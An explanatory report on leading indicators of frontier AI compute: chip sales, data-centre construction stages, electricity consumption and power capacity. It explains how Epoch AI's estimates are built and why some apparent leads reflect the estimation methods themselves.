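# Leading indicators of frontier AI compute: electricity use, data-centre construction and how far they can be trusted

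## What is being predicted, and what makes an indicator lead

A leading indicator of frontier AI compute is a data series that changes before the leading AI developers' computing power does, and so helps forecasters predict it. AI compute is the processing capacity of chips specialised for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, and excludes ordinary computing in the same data centres. Frontier AI compute is the part available to the few companies that train the most capable models. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same 8-bit performance.

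A forecaster has to choose whether to predict the total capacity available to the leading developers, the largest single site, or the largest training run. Each can change without the others. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million running worldwide. Because others hold so much capacity, one developer can expand without new construction. Anthropic did so in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A developer can also enlarge its biggest training run by taking chips away from other work, which would not appear in construction data.

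Outsiders look for early signs because the companies disclose little. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says Epoch AI created its public database of large sites because their true capacity and progress had remained opaque. Outsiders are interested in compute because of its role in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that slower growth in compute would mean fewer or smaller experiments, fewer algorithmic discoveries and eventually slower gains in model capabilities.

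### Why chips, buildings and power go together

A chip adds to running compute only once it sits in a building that can power and cool it. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data centre without AI. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs over the chips and carries the heat to large chillers or cooling towers outside the building. This outdoor equipment also makes the sites visible from orbit.

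Any of these inputs can hold up the rest. In 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* reported, Satya Nadella said that Microsoft had chips in inventory that it could not plug in. The company was short of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and water connected. As a rough rule:

running compute = the smaller of (chips delivered) and (chips that powered, cooled space can hold)

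A series that tracks the scarce input is a better guide to running compute than one that tracks the plentiful input, which can rise for months with no effect. For example, counting Microsoft's chip deliveries in 2025 would have overstated the compute it was running. The scarce input also changes over time, so an indicator that worked during a chip shortage may fail during a power shortage.

### The sequence from plan to use

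A company first decides to invest, then secures land and asks a utility for a grid connection. It applies for permits, clears the ground and builds the shell. Contractors install chillers, generators and a substation. Racks of chips arrive, technicians connect and test them, and workloads begin to run.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates many of these steps at a Texas campus where the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Land clearing for the first two buildings began around the end of May 2024. By late June 2025 the first building had its chillers and Oracle had started to deliver racks. That building was fully running around 26 September 2025, sixteen months after clearing began. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of the eight buildings were fully running at the start of November 2026.

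These steps do not always happen in the same order. A 200-megawatt substation had stood near the Abilene site since 2022, before any land was cleared. Other power equipment came late. Cleanview's project profile, *Stargate Abilene*, records that Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024, the month it completed the first shell, and applied for an air permit for on-site generation only in January 2025. Developers have a strong reason to generate their own power. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* reports that a shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, but that grid power takes an average of four years from request to delivery, based on figures from the property firm JLL.

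The table places the candidate series on this sequence.

| Stage | Series that record it | Timing against running compute |
|---|---|---|
| Investment decision | Announcements, guidance on future capital spending | Could lead by one to several years |
| Land and grid request | Connection queues, utility load forecasts | Could lead by years |
| Permits | Air, water and building permit filings | Could lead by months or years |
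| Land clearing and shell | Satellite images, construction spending | Could lead by about five months (from the roof) to well over a year (from clearing) |
| Cooling and power equipment | Satellite images, equipment orders | Could lead by months; orders come before installation |
| Chip installation | Chip sales, most actual capital spending | Could lead by weeks to two quarters |
| Running workloads | Electricity use | Coincides; published totals come later |

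The five months in the table are a working assumption by Epoch AI, which allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

Capital spending appears twice because guidance and actual spending belong to different stages. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a cost of $38 billion for each gigawatt of IT power (the power that the computing hardware alone needs), of which $26 billion is for servers and networking. Most of the money therefore goes on equipment that arrives near the end, so a company's forecast of next year's spending gives much earlier notice of new compute than its report of last quarter's.

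Electricity use cannot be a leading indicator of compute, because chips draw power as they run. It also tracks how busy a data centre is more closely than it tracks capacity. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of a site's capacity, so a data centre that gets busier can draw more power without adding chips.

Earlier stages give more warning but less certainty. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted over 9 gigawatts of planned capacity at seven American sites in April 2026, but only the Abilene site was running. OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took on an adjacent 900-megawatt project with Crusoe. That change made little difference to forecasts of total AI compute, but a forecast of OpenAI's compute at Abilene that included the expansion would have been 900 megawatts too high.

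Even the last stage is hard to judge from outside. The same April report estimated that Abilene had 0.6 gigawatts running, or four buildings. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, which fits two buildings, and Epoch AI now says the third and fourth started running in late May. The estimate was about double the actual capacity, even though the site was closely watched.

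### Leading, coincident and lagging

The terms "leading", "coincident" and "lagging" indicator come from economists who study recessions. In Eurostat's *Leading indicator* (2021), a leading indicator changes before general economic conditions do, a coincident indicator changes at the same time, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. The same definitions apply to AI compute if running compute replaces economic conditions. The lead time is the interval between a change in the indicator and the matching change in running compute.

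Zarnowitz (1992), in *Cyclical Indicators*, found that the series that tend to lead are largely flows and prices, such as new orders. They respond quickly to changing conditions, but also to random disturbances, so they are volatile. Lagging series include large accumulated totals, which barely fluctuate. A forecaster who wants early warning therefore has to accept more false alarms.

Whether a series leads or lags can also change over time. American industrial production lagged at most business-cycle peaks between 1920 and 1937 but led at most of them between 1948 and 1981, a shift that Zarnowitz tentatively linked to industry's shrinking share of employment. AI infrastructure changes faster. Epoch AI notes that in May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave reported a gap of about three months between the delivery of hardware and the first income from it, and that by the end of that year it reported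 income "within weeks" of delivery.

A coincident series can still be useful if it is published before the target. The Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* describes an index of employment, production, income and sales that moves with the economy and is available well before GDP. Electricity data could serve the same purpose for AI compute if they were published before the developers' own disclosures, which are rare and often come long after the event.

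In statistics, a lag is a shift in time, so chip sales at a lag of two quarters are the sales from two quarters ago. The choice of lag can matter a great deal when the market is growing fast. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of these were running at that date if chips take one quarter to enter service, and about 12 million if they take two.

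### Stocks, flows and growth rates

A stock is an amount at a moment, such as all the AI compute running on 31 December. A flow is an amount per period, such as the compute added between October and December. Ignoring retired chips, the flow is the change in the stock. One can rise while the other falls, as in this made-up example, where capacity is in thousands of H100-equivalents and the starting stock is 100.

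| Quarter | New capacity (flow) | Total at end of quarter (stock) | Growth of the stock | Change in its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 120 | 20.0% | 0.182 |
| 2 | 30 | 150 | 25.0% | 0.223 |
| 3 | 36 | 186 | 24.0% | 0.215 |
| 4 | 40 | 226 | 21.5% | 0.195 |
| 5 | 30 | 256 | 13.3% | 0.125 |

Whether a series leads depends on which form of the target the forecaster is predicting. New capacity turns down in quarter 5, but the stock keeps rising as long as additions exceed retirements. The downturn therefore gives early warning of a possible peak in the stock's level, but it comes three quarters after the stock's growth rate peaked in quarter 2.

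The growth rate fell in quarter 3 because the flow grew by only 20 percent after the stock had grown by 25 percent. Something similar may be happening with real AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. If additions grow 2.7-fold again in 2026, the stock will grow 2.8-fold, which is slower than in 2025 even if nobody cuts orders.

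Real flows are also noisy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 681,000 in the fourth. A forecaster who followed only those models would have seen sales fall by 14 percent. But the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. Nvidia also sold about 201,000 of its newer, faster B200 chips in the fourth quarter, so total sales kept growing as customers changed models.

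Forecasters usually work with the logarithm of compute because compute grows by multiplication. An increase from 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents and one from 10 to 20 million are both doublings, so they are the same size on a logarithmic scale, although the second looks ten times as large on an ordinary chart. Growth at a constant percentage rate makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The change in the natural logarithm over a period is a growth rate that can be added across periods. Percentages can't be added this way, because four quarters of 25 percent growth compound to 144 percent, not 100. Logarithms can also be used to calculate doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so they double every ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.76 years, or about nine months.

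### Predicting the trend and predicting a departure from it

The straight line suggests a way to split the forecasting problem. Let C be AI compute at time t, and write

ln C = a + bt + d

where a + bt is the trend line and d is the departure from it, positive when compute runs ahead of trend and negative when it falls behind.

Predicting that compute will keep growing requires only the first part, the trend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a forecaster can extend that trend without any other indicator. Construction spending, chip sales and electricity demand have been rising too, but none has yet given the forecaster information beyond that extrapolation. Two series that both rise will correlate even if they have no connection, a problem statisticians call spurious regression. A useful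 indicator helps predict d, compute's departure from its trend, by moving differently before that departure happens.

The OECD's composite leading indicators (2020) are designed to anticipate turning points in the gap between GDP and its long-term trend, six to nine months ahead. They indicate only direction. A reading far from 100 gives more confidence that GDP will be above or below trend, but doesn't measure by how much. Forecasters of AI compute also need to know the size of a change, such as whether growth will slow from threefold a year to 2.8-fold or to twofold.

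Business-cycle economists also have many more turning points to learn from. Zarnowitz could compare the timing of indicators at fifteen downturns between 1887 and 1937. Epoch AI's sales estimates begin in 2022, and the world's stock of AI compute has only grown since then, so forecasters can study changes in its growth rate but no downturns. The clearest change is in quarterly additions, which grew at an annual rate of roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown but finds them statistically insignificant and adds that they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Zarnowitz described the same difficulty in interpreting slowdowns in the business cycle. A slowdown preceded each of the seven American recessions from 1948 to 1980, but other slowdowns passed without a recession, and the two kinds were particularly hard to tell apart at the time.

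OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and Epoch AI calculated that this trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. It expected a delay until about 2035, arguing that each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. Renting chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. If that is right, the lead times of the indicators will lengthen too, and a relationship estimated on the small sites of 2023 will be misleading for the large ones of 2028. It is too soon to judge this argument, which concerns the next decade, but so far planned spending has grown faster than the trend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at three times the 2025 figure.

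## How frontier AI compute is measured

Outsiders estimate frontier AI compute from indirect information, such as chipmakers' revenue or a building's power supply. They can estimate total compute, the largest single site or the largest training run, and Epoch AI publishes estimates of all three. It gives total compute and the largest site as capacities, in H100-equivalents. The size of a training run is an amount of work, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips perform.

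### Growth rates and the data behind them

| Target | Growth per year | 90% range | Doubling time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute sold worldwide each quarter, since 2022 | 3.3× | 2.7–4.1× | 7 months | At most 16 quarters |
| AI compute sold worldwide each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | – | 9 months | About 10 quarters |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | About 4× | – | About 6 months | 3 year-end values |
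| Largest single site, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 2.3–5.1× | 7 months | 10 records |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× | 5.2 months | Estimates for top-five models |

The two annual growth rates for compute sold worldwide differ because they cover different periods. Epoch AI obtained the 3.3-fold rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales from 2022 onwards, which includes the surge of 2023. Its October 2026 estimate of 2.5-fold starts in 2024, after the surge. An older Epoch AI estimate, which covers only the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, goes back to 2019 and gives 2.3-fold. In a two-year forecast, the 3.3-fold rate multiplies quarterly sales by about 11 and the 2.5-fold rate by about 6.

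Epoch AI estimated the 3.3-fold growth rate by fitting a line to sales, but also used it for total capacity, which can grow at a different rate from sales.

The growth rate for the largest site is less certain than its doubling time suggests. Epoch AI expects its estimate for each record-holding site to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity, and within three months of the true opening date, about 80 percent of the time. To test how much such errors affect the trend, it randomly altered the data 1,000 times and refitted the trend each time. The middle 90 percent of results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year, or doubling times of ten to five months. Over two years, those rates compound to between 5-fold and 26-fold growth. Epoch AI calls the annual range illustrative, not a true confidence interval.

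*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slower rate over a longer period. It collected public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months.

The record also moves in jumps. It stayed at about 100,000 H100-equivalents from September 2024 until February 2025, when it doubled. Turning the ten records into a monthly series would add no information. In a June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to trend around the end of that year. (SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.) If that is right, the record will be nearly flat for a year while the industry keeps building.

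### From company accounts to H100-equivalents

Estimates of total compute start with chipmakers' accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products, and analysts and journalists report prices and the mix of models. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price

H100-equivalents = chips sold × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

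Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025. At $43,000 each, they cost about $23 billion. A B300 performs about 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so these chips add about 1.37 million H100-equivalents. The calculation uses an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's data sheets normally show twice the speed that applies to most uses, because they assume the chip can skip some of the arithmetic. An analyst who uses the data-sheet number for one chip but not the other will be wrong by a factor of two.

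Growth in H100-equivalents can differ from growth in the number of chips when customers change chip models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. But the compute in those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful.

Most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed shipments directly, and least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, which rely on indirect evidence.

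H100-equivalents also measure theoretical speed. Actual performance depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, which matter particularly when a model is answering users. Epoch AI designed an index to account for this, and by that index the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster estimating how many users AI can serve would therefore get a very different growth rate from the same chip sales.

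### From a site's power to its chips

Chip sales do not reveal where the chips went. For a single site, Epoch AI usually begins with IT power, which it estimates from cooling equipment, permits and company statements. It then works out how many chips that power could run:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the rest of the computing hardware, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. For Nvidia servers, Epoch AI calculates it from data sheets, and for other servers it uses 1.74, which it derived from the specifications of an Nvidia rack with 72 B200 chips.

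For example, at the Abilene campus, Epoch AI had six estimates of the facility power of each building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. At that figure, the eight buildings need 1,176 megawatts. For companies other than the largest cloud providers, Epoch AI usually uses a ratio of facility power to IT power (the peak PUE) of 1.4. Dividing by 1.4 gives 840 megawatts of IT power, slightly more than the 824 megawatts in Epoch AI's list of sites.

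Suppose the site uses only B200 chips. Each has a rated power of 1,200 watts, or 2,088 watts with overhead, so 824 megawatts can run about 395,000 of them. Multiplying by 2.53 gives 997,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lists 1,019,000, about 2 percent more.

The same 824 megawatts would power a different amount of compute with other chips. This table repeats the calculation for each chip, assuming the same overhead.

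| Assumed chip | Rated power (watts) | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 | 0.67 | 638,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1.00 | 677,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 | 2.53 | 855,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 | 2.53 | 997,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 960 | 2.33 | 1,150,000 |

Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses Trainium chips, has 26 percent more IT power than Abilene but 20 percent less compute.

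Companies often do not disclose which chips they have installed. When they don't, Epoch AI infers the chip type from what the owner was buying one quarter before the site opened. For example, it assumes B200s for a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025. This is reasonable, but the compute estimate would be wrong if the company had held chips back or moved older ones in.

Epoch AI publishes different values for Colossus 2, the largest site. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but its list of sites gives 1.1 million. The difference equals about three months of growth at the usual rate for the largest site on record. Anyone using these data should save a dated copy and avoid mixing values from different pages.

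### How the estimates can create a false lead

These methods cause trouble for anyone testing whether electricity predicts compute. When Epoch AI infers a site's compute from its power,

ln(compute) = ln(IT power) + ln(compute per watt of the assumed chip)

As long as the assumed chip stays the same, estimated compute changes by the same percentage as power. The two are perfectly correlated even if the building is half empty, so a statistical test on such data would only reproduce the formula used to calculate compute from power.

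Sites with disclosed chip counts can't always be used to test how chip numbers relate to power, because Epoch AI sometimes estimates a site's power from its chip count. A proper test needs a site where the chip count and the measured power come from different sources.

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. It multiplied the number of chips by their rated power and then by 2.5 to account for other equipment and cooling. The estimate is useful for judging the scale of demand, but it includes no electricity readings. It is also not an independent check on estimates of total AI compute, because both are calculated from the same sales figures.

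The estimate of OpenAI's compute is also based on power. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power therefore grew roughly ninefold, while Epoch AI estimates that compute grew seventeenfold, based on its assumptions about which chips OpenAI used. The estimated level of compute has some independent support, because Epoch AI got a broadly similar result for 2025 by combining reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing with plausible hourly prices for chips.

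A second difficulty is that some lags are assumptions. Epoch AI's reference estimate of running compute at the end of 2025 is total chip sales up to the end of September. A test of whether chip sales lead this series would find a lead of exactly one quarter and a perfect fit, because Epoch AI built that lag into the estimate. Projected opening dates have the same problem, because Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. To measure the real lag, a researcher needs dates of first operation from a separate source, such as company statements or thermal images.

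The date of a chip sale is also ambiguous, because Nvidia may record revenue when it sells chips to a server manufacturer, before any cloud company receives them. The time from recorded sale to first use can therefore be longer than the installation time a cloud company reports.

Reporting periods make the timing even less certain. Nvidia's financial quarters end in late January, April, July and October. To convert them to calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes that sales were constant within each financial quarter. For example, a chipmaker might sell 30,000 chips a month until the end of September and 90,000 in October. Its accounts would show 150,000 for August to October, or 50,000 a month. The estimate for July to September would then be 130,000 chips instead of the true 90,000, and part of October's jump would appear a quarter early. An indicator that rose one quarter before sales would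 seem to rise at the same time as them.

For some chips, the underlying figures cover half a year or a whole year. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists exactly 125,000 Trainium2 chips in each of the first three quarters of 2024, and 575,000 in each of the last two quarters of 2025. Those entries can help with a yearly total but can't be used to tell which quarter was stronger.

The newest values need particular care. Epoch AI filled gaps in its estimate of total AI power for the last quarter of 2025 by assuming that Nvidia, Google and AMD sales had grown at their average rate since early 2024. The estimate could not show a slowdown in that quarter until the companies published their accounts.

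Adding up the known sites would avoid some of these problems, but part of any increase between two versions of Epoch AI's database comes from finding more sites rather than from new construction. Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 26 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of March 2026 and 46 percent in early December, with a range of 30 to 79 percent for the later figure.

### Why training runs can part from the buildout

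The compute of a training run depends on how a developer uses its chips as well as how many it has:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time in seconds

A site the size of Abilene, running at an assumed 30 percent of its peak 8-bit speed, would perform 10^26 operations in just under two days. The same work would take about twice as long with 16-bit numbers. The largest known run in Epoch AI's data, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take the same site about ten days at 8-bit. At this scale, the size of a run depends largely on how much time and capacity the developer gives it.

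In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

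Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that some of the models under 10²⁶ FLOPs had advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. The compute figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its answers, according to a Twitter clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

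"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to that post that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov had previously guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, but now thinks several of them were below 10^26. If so, the earlier guess was at least three times too high for those models.

This casts more doubt on the growth rate for training compute than on the other two. The fivefold rate relies on estimates for models whose developers mostly keep their training compute secret, and Epoch AI acknowledges having limited data on them since early 2025. Overestimating every model by the same factor would leave the growth rate unchanged, but overestimating only the recent ones would make growth look too fast. Anthropic's statement covers one company and gives only an upper limit, so it isn't enough to tell which has happened.

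The most capable models need not come from the largest training runs. Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with models that used less than a fifth of the estimated compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model, even though Anthropic's total compute was growing fast. Construction and chip sales can therefore be poor predictors of the size of a developer's next training run, even when they predict how much compute it will have.

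### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The estimates cover all the compute used for research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
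| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running worldwide. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, and most of its compute was at two sites where it had disclosed the chips.

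In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development and half for inference. Research and development had taken a larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI has found the same pattern at other developers. If it also held at OpenAI in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of the company's compute, so OpenAI could have made them much larger by moving compute from experiments.

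Google and Meta use only part of their AI compute for their own frontier AI. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the rest with other internal work. According to outside estimates, Meta's compute in mid-2025 was split about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI thinks Meta has probably shifted compute towards frontier AI since then.

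What counts as "OpenAI's compute" is also debatable. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that OpenAI does not control but earns some revenue from. Including those chips would add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total, and perhaps as much as 50 percent. Better information may come from developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures that the company has begun to publish, one of which is how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures.

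## What electricity consumption shows about AI compute

Analysts can turn a reading of electricity use into an estimate of AI compute by following the power from the meter to the chips:

AI compute in use = electricity drawn × share reaching AI chips × operations per unit of energy

Suppose a data centre draws 1 gigawatt, or a billion joules a second, with Nvidia B200 chips running at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that other server parts multiply the power the chips need by 1.53, network switches and similar equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and other building loads multiply it again by 1.4. The combined factor is 2.44, so about 41 percent of the power, or 410 megawatts, reaches the chips. A B200 performs about 4.17 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, so the site performs about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations a second, equivalent to about 864,000 H100s.

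The share of power that reaches the chips is uncertain. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives 50 to 60 percent for GPUs in the largest cloud companies' data centres. Cooling explains part of the gap. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 applies when a site is running at full capacity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) estimates an annual average of only 1.145 for American data centres with AI equipment. At that ratio, half of the power reaches the chips, and a gigawatt implies 22 percent more compute than at 1.4. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* puts servers at about 60 percent of electricity use in modern data centres, but that includes servers with no AI chips.

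### From levels to growth rates

Because the three terms multiply, their growth factors multiply too:

growth in compute = growth in electricity × growth in share × growth in efficiency

The share of electricity that goes to computing hardly changes at AI sites. The Berkeley team expects the ratio of total power to computing power to fall only from 1.145 in 2024 to 1.136 in 2030. Changes in AI compute therefore depend mainly on how much electricity the sites use and how much computing they get from each unit of it.

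Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single site has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. The record for compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Compute per watt has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year (3.3 ÷ 2.3). These are trends in capacity, and they apply to consumption only if sites keep using about the same fraction of their capacity.

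The result agrees with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which reports that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy efficient each year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI calculates most sites' compute from their power and the efficiency of their chips.

The power trend is based on only six records, and in two of them Amazon's New Carlisle site broke its own record. The trend's 90 percent interval runs from 1.9-fold to 2.7-fold growth a year, so even if the compute trend were exactly right, efficiency could be growing anywhere from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold a year.

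Efficiency also moves in jumps. The table matches the six power records with Epoch AI's compute estimates for the same sites.

| Date | Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 | 80,000 | 340 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 | 200,000 | 720 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 | 300,000 | 750 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 | 470,000 | 750 |
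| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 | 690,000 | 760 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,100,000 | 1,160 |

Between June 2025 and March 2026, power and compute both grew 2.3-fold, because New Carlisle was adding buildings with the same kind of chip. When the record then passed to Colossus 2, which uses more efficient chips, power rose by 4 percent and compute by about 60 percent. A forecaster watching only power would have missed this increase in compute, the largest in absolute terms in the table.

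The growth rate of compute per megawatt also depends on the starting point. It was 1.4-fold a year from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, but 1.9-fold a year when measured from Papillion, six months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), New Carlisle was again the largest site by power in November 2026, at 1,037 megawatts, although Colossus 2 still had more compute.

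Power capacity grew more slowly before the current boom. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had the highest power capacity of any AI supercomputer in January 2019, at 13 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. New Carlisle has 80 times as much, which is growth of about 1.75-fold a year.

Growth may slow again. Epoch AI expects five more power records by mid-2028. The first two are close to the trend, but the three due in 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts. A line fitted to the projected sites rises 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown because construction plans change and its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

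If growth in power use slows, growth in compute need not slow as much, because newer chips can deliver more compute per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have 1,676 megawatts of power and 3.7 million H100-equivalents of compute at the start of 2028. That is about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, nearly twice the figure for Colossus 2. Forecasting compute from electricity use in 2028 therefore requires a forecast of which chips companies will install.

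### What a meter reading can establish

Metered electricity consumption is at best a coincident indicator of AI compute, because chips draw power only once they are running. It becomes a lagging indicator if the readings are published months later.

A prompt electricity reading could still settle whether a site is live, but it gives only a minimum for how much capacity is running. Epoch AI dates the start of Abilene's third and fourth buildings to late May 2026. The first two can draw about 294 megawatts together, at roughly 147 megawatts of facility power each, so a reading of 400 megawatts would have shown that more than two were running. A reading of 250 megawatts would not have ruled that out, because it could have come from either two busy buildings or four half-used ones.

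Readings can also reveal under-use at a site where the number of chips is known. The Berkeley model shows roughly how:

average power = power when busy × share of time busy + idle power × share of time idle

The model assumes that an idle AI server draws 20 percent of its rated power. If we assume for simplicity that a busy one draws all of it, a server that is busy 80 percent of the time averages 84 percent of its rated power, and one that is busy 20 percent averages 36 percent. The first does four times as much work with only 2.3 times the electricity. An analyst who assumed a fixed number of operations per joule would therefore overestimate the work done at the less busy site.

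Nobody outside the companies knows well how much power idle servers draw. The estimate of 20 percent of rated power comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported it. Other industry experts told the Berkeley team that idle power might reach 50 percent in commercial AI data centres, where operators keep servers ready to answer users quickly. A server that is busy a fifth of the time would then average 60 percent of its rated power instead of 36 percent, for the same work.

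Such assumptions have a large effect on national totals. The Berkeley team's main projection for American data centres in 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours). When the team assumes that AI servers draw more power while idle and spend more time answering users, the projection rises to 782 TWh for the same installed equipment.

### How quickly one site disappears in the totals

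A site drawing 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours. This table compares that amount with larger totals. The state and the utility are made-up examples.

| Electricity total | TWh per year | Share taken by a 1-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| World, all uses, 2025 | 28,200 | 0.03% |
| United States, all uses, 2024 | About 4,090 | 0.2% |
| World data centres, 2025 | About 485 | 1.8% |
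| US data centres, 2024 | 192 | 4.6% |
| Example state | 100 | 8.8% |
| Example utility | 20 | 44% |

Real sites run below capacity for much of the year, so their shares would be smaller. Changes in the weather can make their consumption hard to detect in national electricity data. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that India's electricity demand grew by 1.4 percent in 2025, after four years of growth above 6 percent a year, largely because milder temperatures reduced the use of air conditioning and farm pumps. In the United States, air conditioning uses 12 percent of electricity and AI only a few percent, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). A cool summer that cut air-conditioning use by a tenth would save more electricity than five 1-gigawatt sites consume in a year.

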